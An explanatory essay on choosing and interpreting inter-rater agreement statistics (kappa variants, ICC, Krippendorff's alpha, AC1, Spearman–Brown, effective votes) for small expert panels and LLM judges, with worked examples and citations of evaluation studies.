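
In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the range of the scale affects how well people and AI judges agree. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on tasks such as rating the similarity of two sentences, the toxicity of a text or the quality of a summary. Everyone scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the students waited about a week or more before scoring the same items on a different scale.

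The study then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the absolute-agreement form of the ICC. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The students' reliability as a panel was high on all three scales, between 0.941 and 0.957.

The study did not test whether coarse scales are better, because raters could use fractions on every scale. A student could give 3.7 out of 5, for example. Li and colleagues suggest that a scale's range changes which number raters attach to a given level of quality. That is plausible, since a 7 out of 10 can mean "good" to one person and "barely acceptable" to another, but they did not test it.

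The 0–5 scale also came first on only four of the six benchmarks, while 0–100 did best for sentence similarity and 0–10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The difference between 0.853 and 0.840 is small for 150 items. A panel has better reasons to allow half points than to prefer a particular range.

The results for individual benchmarks show more clearly the effect bunched scores can have. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average differed from the students' by about half a point for both sentence similarity and summaries, but the ICC was 0.905 for the former and 0.582 for the latter. Li and colleagues explain that the average error can stay small even when a judge misses the differences between items, whereas the ICC measures error against those differences and also penalises mismatches in level and spread. An error of half a point matters little when items range from 0 to 5, but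 it can be larger than the differences between items that all deserve about a 4.

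## Agreement statistics for a panel of three to five

The ICC that Li and colleagues used is one of several statistics that measure how closely raters agree. On the example panel, the common ones give values from 0.12 to 0.92, all calculated correctly from the same 24 scores. The values differ because the statistics treat chance agreement, near misses and raters' strictness differently, so researchers have to choose the one that fits how they will use the scores.

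### Exact agreement and chance

The simplest statistic is the share of pairs of scores that match exactly. The example panel has 24 pairs, three for each report. C matches A on four reports and B on the other four, so 8 of the 24 pairs match, a share of 0.33.

Chance-corrected coefficients allow for the matches that random marking would produce. Their formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa applies the formula to two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger panels. For Fleiss' kappa, Pₑ is the probability that two scores drawn at random from the whole panel's scores are the same.

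The example panel gave one 1, five 2s, six 3s, eight 4s and four 5s. Pₑ is therefore (1² + 5² + 6² + 8² + 4²) / 24² = 0.247, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.333 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.12.

Moons and Vandervieren (2025) show in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* that Fleiss' kappa cannot fall below −1/(J − 1) for J raters. The limit is −0.5 for three experts and −0.25 for five.

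The three experts here never differ by more than one point, but their Fleiss' kappa is only 0.12 because it counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. In *Measurement Without Validity*, a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, Caban (2026) recommends reporting Fleiss' kappa on ordered scales alongside a coefficient that takes distance into account. If Fleiss' kappa is much lower than the other coefficient, the raters are often only a point apart.

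### Giving credit for near misses

Weighted kappa makes large disagreements count more than small ones. It compares the average disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The linear version measures the disagreement between two scores as the distance between them. The quadratic version squares that distance, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

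B scores every report one point higher than A, so their average squared distance is 1. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared distance over all 64 pairings of A's eight scores with B's eight, which is 3.22. The quadratic kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.22 = 0.69. The linear kappa is 0.30, and Cohen's unweighted kappa is −0.23. De Raadt and colleagues note that critics consider the choice of weights arbitrary, and that some therefore advise against weighted kappas.

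For whole-number scores, quadratic kappa can also be written in terms of the two raters' means (m), variances (s²) and covariance (s_AB):

κ_q = 2s_AB / [s_A² + s_B² + (m_A − m_B)²]

This is also the formula for Lin's concordance coefficient, which researchers often use to compare two measuring instruments. Dividing by the number of reports makes the variances and the covariance all 1.11 here and gives the same result, 0.69. Some software divides by one less than that number, which gives 0.72. Because the variances and the covariance are equal, the result would be 1 without the squared difference between the means.

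Quadratic kappa is higher for A and C (0.79) than for A and B (0.69), whereas the Pearson correlation is higher for A and B (1.00) than for A and C (0.88). Kappa is the better guide here to whether one expert's scores can replace another's, because C's scores are closer to A's than B's are.

### Separating strictness from other disagreement

Weighted kappa compares two raters at a time. The intraclass correlation handles the whole panel at once by dividing the variation in scores into parts. On the example panel, an analysis of variance gives these estimates:

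| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between reports | 1.125 |
| Differences in the experts' strictness | 0.238 |
| Everything else | 0.095 |

The *consistency* form, ICC(3,1), leaves out strictness:

ICC(3,1) = 1.125 / (1.125 + 0.095) = 0.92

The *absolute-agreement* form, ICC(2,1), includes it:

ICC(2,1) = 1.125 / (1.125 + 0.238 + 0.095) = 0.77

The first number in the brackets identifies the statistical model. Model 2 treats the experts as a sample from a larger pool, and model 3 treats them as the only experts of interest. The second number is 1 when the figure describes one expert's score and k when it describes the average of k experts' scores.

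The difference between 0.92 and 0.77 comes entirely from some experts scoring more strictly than others. The consistency form suits studies in which only the order of the items matters. Studies that use a pass mark, or in which the experts divide the items among themselves, need the absolute-agreement form.

ICC(3,1) is still stricter than the Pearson correlation, because it falls when one rater uses a wider range of scores than another. De Raadt and colleagues give an example from a study in which pairs of observers rated a teacher on 35 items. In one pair, both observers gave an average score of 2.97, but their standard deviations were 0.30 and 0.71. Their Pearson correlation was 0.70 and their ICC(3,1) was 0.50.

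*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* bases the choice of ICC on whether the same raters score every item, whether they represent a larger group, whether the study will use one rater's scores or an average, and whether it needs consistency or absolute agreement. The guide calls for papers to report these choices, because the same scores can give quite different values depending on them. A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.92" could be giving the highest of the values possible for the example panel.

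### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it works for any number of raters and allows missing scores. Its interval version uses squared distances. On the example panel, 16 of the 24 pairs of scores for the same report differ by one point and the other eight match, so the average squared distance is 16/24 = 0.667. Across all pairs of the 24 scores, regardless of report, the average is 2.576.

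α = 1 − 0.667/2.576 = 0.74

Alpha is a little lower than ICC(2,1) because it does not estimate each expert's strictness separately. It counts any difference between scores for the same report as disagreement, whichever experts gave them. The two are usually close when every expert scores every report.

Other versions of alpha use different distances. The ordinal version, which Caban recommends for panels of three or more using a 1–5 scale, bases distance on how many scores lie between two categories and gives 0.75. The nominal version ignores distance, as Fleiss' kappa does, and gives 0.15. This is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because alpha corrects for small samples, which matters with only 24 scores. In Caban's study, where four raters each classified 55 papers, nominal alpha and Fleiss' kappa differed by less than 0.001.

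### Does the choice matter in practice?

De Raadt and colleagues compared seven coefficients for two raters: unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa, ICC(3,1), and the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations. They showed that quadratic kappa is never higher than ICC(3,1), and ICC(3,1) is never higher than Pearson's r. Quadratic kappa falls further below ICC(3,1) the more the raters' means differ, and ICC(3,1) falls further below r the more their spreads differ. Both gaps also grow as agreement rises.

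One simulation study ran 10,000 trials in each of eight conditions, with two raters scoring 200 items on a five-point scale. It counted two coefficients as leading to the same conclusion if they differed by no more than 0.10. The ICC, Pearson and Spearman values were always that close to one another. Unweighted and linear kappa were usually much lower, and when the raters' underlying judgements correlated at 0.80, neither was ever within 0.10 of any of those three.

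The real data were less uniform. Seven pathologists had each classified 118 tissue samples into five grades, which gave 21 pairs. Quadratic kappa and r led to the same conclusion for 15 pairs. In the other six, the two pathologists tended to have different mean grades. For one such pair, the means were 2.65 and 1.76, r was 0.57, and quadratic kappa was 0.40.

De Raadt and colleagues recommend Pearson's r when the size of disagreements matters, partly because they consider its use "basically unchallenged". Bland and Altman had challenged it in comparisons of medical instruments. The recommendation also depends on the raters being about equally strict. In De Raadt and colleagues' simulations, the raters' means differed by at most half a standard deviation. The means of A and B differ by nearly 0.9 standard deviations, and their r is 0.31 higher than their quadratic kappa. Researchers should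 therefore compare the raters' means and standard deviations before substituting r for quadratic kappa.

### When nearly every score is the same

When most answers receive the same score, correcting for chance can make Cohen's kappa negative even if raters usually agree. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 90 of them, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90 per cent of the answers, but each passes 95 per cent, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

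If the raters had instead both passed 45 answers, both failed 45, and still disagreed on ten, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa depends on how common each category is, which statisticians call the *prevalence paradox*.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 that is less affected by it. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories and an average pass rate of π, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π):

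Pₑ = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

When the raters pass half the answers, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

Moons and Vandervieren summarise Gwet's argument for changing kappa's chance term, which is estimated from all the ratings as if the raters gave them all at random. Gwet considers this assumption unacceptable. Two competent markers who both pass an obviously correct answer are not guessing, and it seems unfair to lower their coefficient because most of the answers were correct.

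Kraemer and colleagues, whom Moons and Vandervieren cite in reply, argue that high reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when the subjects are very similar. On this view, a kappa near zero is right. Each rater failed five answers, but no answer was failed by both, so the data give no evidence that either rater can recognise a bad answer.

Two people who read nothing and each failed a random 5 per cent of the answers would agree on about 90.5 per cent of them. Their AC1 would be 0.895, slightly higher than for the two raters above. This supports the objection, because it shows that a high AC1 doesn't rule out near-constant marking. AC1 is still a reasonable description of how often two raters reach the same result, but the plain figure of 90 per cent agreement is easier to understand.

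A medical imaging study shows how researchers deal with the problem. Winther, Maschke and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk*, tested software that removes bones from three-dimensional X-ray scans so that doctors can see blood vessels more clearly. Three radiologists scored the bone removal in 180 scans from 1 (complete) to 4 (no useful result), and nearly all the scores were 1.

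Winther and colleagues rejected Krippendorff's alpha because a few mismatches can push it to around zero when almost every score is the same, and the ICC because it is unstable when the items hardly differ. Instead, they reported that all three radiologists gave the same score to 94.4 per cent of the scans, and to 89.1 per cent for damage to other tissue. When asked whether the software had made the vessels easier to assess, every radiologist answered "better" every time, so agreement was 100 per cent. Kappa would be undefined in this case because its formula would divide zero by zero.

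In the paper's counts for bone removal, the radiologists gave a score of 2 to three, seven and one scans respectively, and only one scan received a 2 from two of them. Agreement between pairs of radiologists averaged 96.3 per cent, while chance alone would produce 96.0 per cent. Fleiss' kappa is 0.07 and AC1 is 0.96. The scores are good evidence that the radiologists were satisfied with the software, but poor evidence that they would agree about which scans had failed, since there were almost no failures to judge.

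### How much three experts can show

A panel's scores sample both items and experts. Researchers can often add items, but the panel still has three to five experts. The estimate of how much experts differ in strictness therefore has only two to four *degrees of freedom* (independent comparisons).

On the example panel, the estimated standard deviation of strictness is about 0.49 points. Under the usual assumption that differences are normally distributed, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.24 to 3.1 points. The upper limit is impossible on a five-point scale, where a standard deviation cannot exceed 2, so three experts tell us little about how much strictness varies among experts in general. With five experts and the same estimate, the interval would be about 0.28 to 1.4 points.

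This uncertainty also affects the ICC. The standard 95 per cent interval for ICC(2,1) on the panel is roughly 0.20 to 0.95. For ICC(3,1) it is 0.77 to 0.98, much narrower because ICC(3,1) concerns only these three experts and ignores differences in their strictness. Adding reports would make the comparison of A, B and C more precise, but would add little information about experts outside the panel. Even with thousands of reports, the upper limit for the spread of strictness would be about six times the estimate.

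Many papers calculate an interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing items at random from the study, with replacement, and recalculating the coefficient thousands of times. Moons and Vandervieren illustrate this with three teachers who marked six students' answers to a mathematics question. Their agreement, measured by a generalised form of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Only 89 per cent of the 10,000 bootstrap samples reached the "substantial" level. The highest level that more than 95 per cent of them reached was "fair", two steps lower.

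A bootstrap over items covers uncertainty from the sample of items but not from the choice of experts. On the example panel, every bootstrap sample contains the same one-point gap between A and B, so the interval reflects no uncertainty about that gap. A different pair of experts might have differed by two points or not at all. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, treats uncertainty from the sample of raters and from the sample of subjects (here, items) separately, then combines them as total variance.

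*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* reports a suggested minimum of 30 varied items and three raters for an ICC. The example panel has far too few reports to meet it. Even a study that just meets it has only two degrees of freedom for estimating how much experts differ in strictness, so it can describe its own three experts fairly well but experts in general poorly. Reporting each expert's mean score (2.9, 3.9 and 3.4 in the example panel) takes little effort and shows readers where the disagreement lies, which a single coefficient cannot do.

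### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often attach a word such as "substantial" to a coefficient. The most common labels come from Landis and Koch's scale for kappa:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Moons and Vandervieren note that the paper proposing this scale has more than 92,000 citations but little theory behind it. Landis and Koch introduced the scale for Cohen's kappa with two raters and two categories, and based it on personal experience rather than evidence. The scale does not account for the number of items, raters or categories. On this scale, the agreement between A and B in the example panel would be "poor" by unweighted kappa, "fair" by linear kappa and "substantial" by quadratic kappa. According to the radiology guide, the labels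 are also unsuitable for AC1.

Caban reports that Krippendorff advises drawing firm conclusions only when alpha is 0.80 or above, and tentative ones from 0.667. The example panel's 0.74 would allow only tentative conclusions. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory evaluations of AI agents, 0.70 for scores of safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released or complies with regulations.

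It makes sense to require higher agreement when the consequences are greater, but the exact thresholds are conventions. Caban, for example, describes a related threshold, an ICC of 0.70 for simulated users, as a round number slightly above Krippendorff's minimum. Whatever the threshold, it is still necessary to check how the disagreement affects the result. If it changes which AI system wins a comparison, the agreement is too low for that purpose, however it is labelled.

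### Averaging more experts

Researchers can make up for unreliable individual scores by averaging several experts. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability of one, ρ:

R_k = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

On the example panel, ICC(2,1) is 0.77 for one expert. For the average of three experts' scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 3 × 0.77 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 0.91.

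Averaging experts' scores improves reliability more when single scores are unreliable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts in Japan to rate 18 simulated counselling sessions, in which AI systems played both the counsellor and the client. On the scale for how well the counsellor encouraged the client to talk about change, ICC(2,1) was 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.39), so a single expert's score gave little information about a session. The ICC for the average of 15 experts' scores was 0.79, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

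However, each expert rated only some of the sessions, so each session had 8 to 10 ratings rather than 15. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore warn that 0.79 does not directly estimate the reliability of the averages they used. The formula gives 0.69 for nine raters. For three and five experts, the usual panel sizes in blind evaluations, it gives 0.43 and 0.56.

Some disagreements are too large to average away with a panel of realistic size. The sessions were also scored on how well the counsellor responded to a client's reasons for not changing. The ICC was only 0.03 for one expert and 0.30 for 15. By the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 130 experts. Agreement was probably low because the simulated clients showed little resistance, which gave the experts few chances to see the skill.

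The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent and so tend to cancel out in the average. It therefore counts any mistakes the experts share as real differences between items. Suppose half of the shared variation behind the ICC of 0.20 came from a common liking for polite counsellors. The formula would still give 0.79 for 15 experts, but only about 0.39 of the variation in their averages would reflect the quality of the counselling. Adding more experts could never raise this share above one half.

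The AI evaluators in the same study had a similar problem. Each of four systems scored every session three times. For overall quality, GPT-5.5 had an ICC of 0.72 for one run and 0.89 for the average of three, but its scores were on average 1.53 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale. Averaging the runs reduced random variation but did not change the gap from the experts.

### What published evaluations report

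Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents and related systems and coded which agreement statistic each used and whether it suited the study's design.

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| No agreement statistic of the relevant kind | 26 |
| Statistic that did not suit the design | 11 |
| Percentage agreement only | 5 |
| Suitable statistic, incompletely reported | 2 |
| Suitable statistic with threshold and reasons | 11 |

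Caban's main finding is that 26 of the 55 papers (47 per cent) gave no chance-corrected statistic. This may understate the problem, because the five papers that gave only percentage agreement did not correct for chance either. One of the 26 used Pearson correlations for safety ratings from 112 people. Others, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix software problems, graded results with automatic tests. These papers had no second rater to compare, so it is less surprising that they gave no agreement statistic, although someone still has to check that the automatic tests measure the right thing.

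Caban coded all the papers alone and then checked the coding with three language models from different companies. Each model read the full text of every paper five times without seeing Caban's codes. The four sets of codes agreed well on which statistic a paper reported, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834. Alpha was only 0.536 on whether and how a paper had misused its statistic, which is below Caban's minimum for exploratory work.

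The broader claim that 80 per cent of the papers had some statistical problem is therefore much less secure. The figure ranged from 60.7 to 84.4 per cent, depending on the coder. Between 8 and 10 per cent of the quotations that the models gave to support their codes did not appear in the papers.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences over method. Caban counts a study as mismatched if it has three or more raters and averages Cohen's kappa over all pairs. But this is an established way to extend kappa to larger panels, known as Light's kappa, and its result is often close to Fleiss' kappa.

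The survey shows that prominent papers often omit these statistics, but 47 per cent is not an estimate for the whole field. Caban chose papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, and one of the nine groups consisted of papers already known to use unsuitable statistics. Five of the papers did no rating of their own, so they had no agreement to report.

### Choosing a coefficient

When a panel of three to five experts scores every item from 1 to 5, the choice of agreement statistic depends mainly on how the researchers will use the scores.

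| Question | Statistic | Example panel |
|---|---|---|
| How often do two experts give the same score? | Exact agreement | 0.33 |
| How often do they match beyond chance, if categories have no order? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.12 |
| How close are two particular experts' scores? | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.69 (A and B) |
| Do the experts separate the items in the same way, apart from strictness? | ICC(3,1) | 0.92 |
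| Can one expert's score stand in for another's? | ICC(2,1) | 0.77 |
| How close are the scores if some are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal or interval | 0.74–0.75 |
| How reliable is the average of the panel? | ICC(2,k) | 0.91 |

If nearly all the scores are the same, the full table of counts is more informative than any coefficient. Otherwise, an absolute-agreement ICC or Krippendorff's alpha, reported with an interval and each expert's mean, is usually more useful to readers than an average Pearson correlation.

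None of these statistics tests whether the experts worked independently or whether their scores are valid. If B and C had copied A's scores without reading the reports, every value in the table would be 1.

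## Why correlation cannot show independence

Exact copying is the crudest form of mechanically homogeneous scoring. Raters can avoid judging the items in several other ways, most of which also produce a high r.

| How the raters scored | Typical r between them |
|---|---|
| Gave nearly every item the same mark | Undefined or unstable |
| Copied a colleague, or copied and added a constant | 1 |
| Copied a colleague and altered some scores | High, but below 1 |
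| Followed the same formula or cue, such as length | High |
| Entered scores from the same AI assistant | Usually high |

Near-constant marks are the exception, because r depends on variation in the marks. Raters who give them are not always careless. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, had raters check whether each submission included its metadata. Every submission did, so one group of raters gave the same mark throughout and r was undefined. The only disagreements came from a rater in the other group who had misapplied the check.

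In the example panel, someone who copied A's scores and added a point to every odd-numbered report would produce C's scores exactly. The correlation r(A,C) is therefore 0.88 whether C read all eight reports carefully or copied A's scores this way without reading any.

Raters can also follow a common cue without meeting. Suppose eight reports range from 300 to 1,700 words in steps of 200. One rater gives a 1 to reports under 400 words, a 2 to those from 400 to 799 words, and so on. The other gives a 2 to reports under 600 words, a 3 to those from 600 to 999 words, and so on. Their scores match on four of the eight reports and correlate at 0.91, though neither rater has considered the reports' content. A shared rubric is also a common cue, though a legitimate one.

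Some cues, such as an answer's position, are harder to notice than length. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models scored one another's answers. The answer that always came first received 0.39 points more, on a ten-point scale, than when the order was random. Because the first answer always came from the same model, position may not have been the only cause. But any such bias that judges share makes their scores rise together.

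Two raters who use the same AI assistant may believe they are working separately because they word their requests differently. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven language models check whether product descriptions supported claims such as an item's colour, using three differently worded prompts for each model. Verdicts from the same model agreed closely across prompts. A majority vote of three different models was right 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts.

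### How far a high r should change a reader's mind

An r below 1 rules out only exact copying, including copying with a constant shift or stretch. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result supports independent judgement. It is the probability of the result if experts judge independently, divided by its probability if they score mechanically. A reader multiplies their prior odds of independent judgement by this ratio to update them.

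Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure, or gives odds of 9 to 1, that a panel judged independently. The panel then reports an r between 0.80 and 0.99. For illustration, assume that half of all honest, competent panels get such a result, and that the five kinds of mechanical scoring in the table are equally common. The chance of such a result might be 0.1 for near-constant marks, 0 for exact copying, 0.9 for copying with alterations, and 0.7 each for a common cue and a common AI assistant, which gives an average of 0.48.

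Likelihood ratio = 0.50 / 0.48 = 1.04

The reader's confidence rises from 90 to 90.4 per cent.

The argument from imperfect correlation relies only on r being below 1. If 99 per cent of honest panels and 80 per cent of mechanical ones meet that condition, the likelihood ratio is 1.24, and a reader's confidence that the panel is honest rises from 90 to about 92 per cent. A perfect correlation would be far more informative. It would occur in 1 per cent of honest panels and 20 per cent of mechanical ones, so it would cut the reader's confidence from 90 to 31 per cent.

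These probabilities are invented, and the most important of them is how often honest experts reach a high r. It varies greatly between tasks.

### How strongly separate experts correlate

The European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, asks panels of six astronomers to grade applications for observing time from 1 (best) to 5. Each referee first grades the applications without seeing the others' grades. Patat (2018), in *Peer-Review Under Review*, analysed eight years of these grades. Across 2,445 pairs of referees, the mean correlation between the two referees' grades was 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.18. About 11 per cent of the pairs had a correlation of zero or less, and about 7 per cent had one above 0.5. When one referee placed an application in the top quarter, another did the same 34 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

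On a task like this, few honest pairs would reach 0.80. If even 5 per cent did, the likelihood ratio in the example above would be 0.05 / 0.48, or about 0.1, and the reader's confidence in independent judgement would fall from 90 to 48 per cent. Honest markers would agree more often on Linux commands, because a command often plainly works or fails. If 95 per cent of honest pairs reached 0.80 there, the ratio would be about 2 and confidence would rise to 95 per cent. The same correlation can therefore sharply lower confidence in one study and slightly raise it in another.

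The telescope figure may be low for reasons unrelated to independence. Many referees graded in half-point steps, but by the rounding formula this lowered r only from about 0.23 to 0.22. The narrow range of quality probably matters more. Only 22 per cent of grades were in the rejection range (worse than 3), so referees were mostly comparing good proposals with each other. They also used the scale differently from one another, and r corrects for only some of those differences.

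Patat estimates that the random element in a referee's grade varied 1.7 times as much as the proposals' true quality. This estimate assumes that each proposal has one true grade, which Patat calls debatable. Two astronomers may reasonably value different kinds of science, so part of their disagreement may not be error. Referees may also agree for reasons other than insight, since Patat notes that an applicant team's history and visibility can influence them.

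The 16 managers in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* agreed even less, with a mean correlation of 0.16. They rated AI-written advice for ten business scenarios on four criteria. Their average score on each criterion was between 4.45 and 4.66 out of 5, which left little room for the scores to show how each manager ranked the advice. The most similar pair still correlated at 0.88, so a correlation as high as r(A,C) can occur in a panel that hardly agrees.

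A low agreement coefficient does not show independence either. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) describes four examiners who had long shared a way of rating, partly reached by consensus. On six counselling sessions they rated in common, 94 per cent of their paired scores were within one point of each other, yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24. The paper attributes the low alpha to the sessions' narrow range of scores.

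### Shared insight and shared error

Experts who worked apart may still agree because they all make the same mistake. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined what a second opinion adds. Suppose one expert approves 80 per cent of good reports and 20 per cent of bad ones. The expert's approval then multiplies the odds that a report is good by 0.80 / 0.20, or 4. If a second expert is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, approval from both multiplies the odds by 16.

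If the second expert merely follows the first, they are just as likely to agree on a bad report as on a good one, so the odds still rise only fourfold. Goldman shows that the second expert adds nothing even if they follow the first only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, as long as the rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. This undermines the argument from imperfect correlation, because occasional disagreement is not in itself a sign of judgement.

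For Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds evidence if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. An expert can meet this condition by judging separately, or by hearing the first expert's reasons and testing them for flaws. Judging separately does not guarantee it, because, as Goldman points out, people in the same field are often influenced by the same third expert.

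Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's case against followers is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Zach Barnett instead asks whether one should have expected the experts to agree. If their agreement was certain in advance, two opinions are worth no more than one. Even on Coady's view, a reader would still need to know how a rater came to follow a colleague, which a list of scores does not show.

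The same problem appears in the mathematics of r. Put each rater's scores in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let v be the validity of each rater, meaning the correlation between their scores and the items' true quality T. The scores are then

x₁ = vT + √(1 − v²) e₁

x₂ = vT + √(1 − v²) e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the raters' errors, also in standard units and unrelated to T. The correlation between the raters is the average of x₁ times x₂. The products of T with the errors average zero, which leaves

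r = v² + (1 − v²)c

where c is the correlation between the errors. The first term comes from quality that both raters recognise, and the second from mistakes they share. An r of 0.81 fits very different panels:

| Validity, v | Error correlation, c | From shared insight | From shared error | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

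In the top row, both raters are excellent and their mistakes are unrelated. In the bottom row, their scores have nothing to do with quality. Scoring more items would make r more precise but would not distinguish these cases, since one equation cannot determine two unknowns. However, if c is not negative, v cannot exceed √r, which is 0.9 here.

Researchers often remove the second unknown by assuming that c is zero. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* shows that if two methods have independent noise and correlate with the truth at 0.9 and 0.8, they will correlate with each other at about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Inferring from 0.72 that the methods are accurate is sound only if their noise really is independent. Classical test theory, the basis of most reliability statistics, also assumes uncorrelated errors, as *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*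 explains.

Adding more raters does not remove the difficulty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a panel's scores cannot by themselves reveal an error that all its members share. If every expert gives long reports an extra half point, the scores are the same as if long reports really were half a point better and the experts had no bias. Telling the two cases apart takes outside information or further assumptions.

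A shared bias can do more damage when agreement is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested how often biased AI judges lead researchers to find a difference between two equally good systems. With ratings on short ordered scales and most agreement measures, the risk was worst when the judge's agreement with people would count as "almost perfect". The risk was still high at an agreement of 0.90 and returned to normal only above 0.99. One likely reason is that a more precise judge has less random noise to hide the bias.

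For yes-or-no judgements, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two judges accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the shares are 10 and 5 per cent and the errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of false claims pass both judges. With ρ = 0.3, the figure is about 2.5 per cent, and it can reach 5 per cent if the first judge accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

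Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37 per cent of the claims that two language models both accepted were false. They could detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers by also asking about the opposite claim. Two models that both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this check cannot distinguish them from two models that are right.

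### The method of triads

Three raters give three correlations, which seems to solve the problem of too many unknowns. If all the errors are independent, each correlation is the product of two validities: r₁₂ = v₁v₂, r₁₃ = v₁v₃ and r₂₃ = v₂v₃. Solving for the first rater gives

v₁ = √(r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃)

This is the *method of triads*. *Validity of self-reported sleep duration in the Cancer Prevention Study–3* used it to estimate how well survey answers measure sleep, by comparing them with a diary and a wearable device. The study assumes that each measurement has a positive straight-line relation to true sleep duration and that the random errors are independent. Independence is plausible for the survey and the device, because the device doesn't rely on memory. It is less plausible for the survey and the diary, because the same person fills in both. It is also less plausible for experts with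 the same training.

On the example panel, the method gives A a validity of √(1.00 × 0.88 / 0.88) = 1. B also gets 1, and C gets √(0.88 × 0.88 / 1.00) = 0.88. A and B would get these perfect values even if B had copied A's scores and added a point.

Copying between two raters also lowers the third rater's estimated validity. Suppose A and C each have a validity of 0.7 and independent errors, so their scores correlate at 0.49. If B copies A, r(A,B) is 1 and r(B,C) is also 0.49. The method then estimates A's and B's validity as 1 and C's as 0.49.

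The calculation sometimes shows that an assumption is false. For example, correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give one rater an estimated validity of 1.04, which is impossible because validity cannot exceed 1. But if three raters share an error, every pair of them can correlate at 0.81, and the method will then estimate each rater's validity as 0.9, even if it is 0.3.

### How many votes a panel is worth

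If researchers can measure the raters' errors, they can calculate how much shared error reduces the value of a panel. Suppose k raters have errors of equal size whose average correlation is c. The *effective number of votes* is the number of raters with independent errors whose average would be equally precise:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)c]

Five raters count as five independent votes when c = 0, but as only 1.95 when c = 0.39. At c = 0.39, adding more raters could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

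The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine language models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people who had judged the same pair. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against a predicted 94 per cent for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected under independence.

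Using models from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers.

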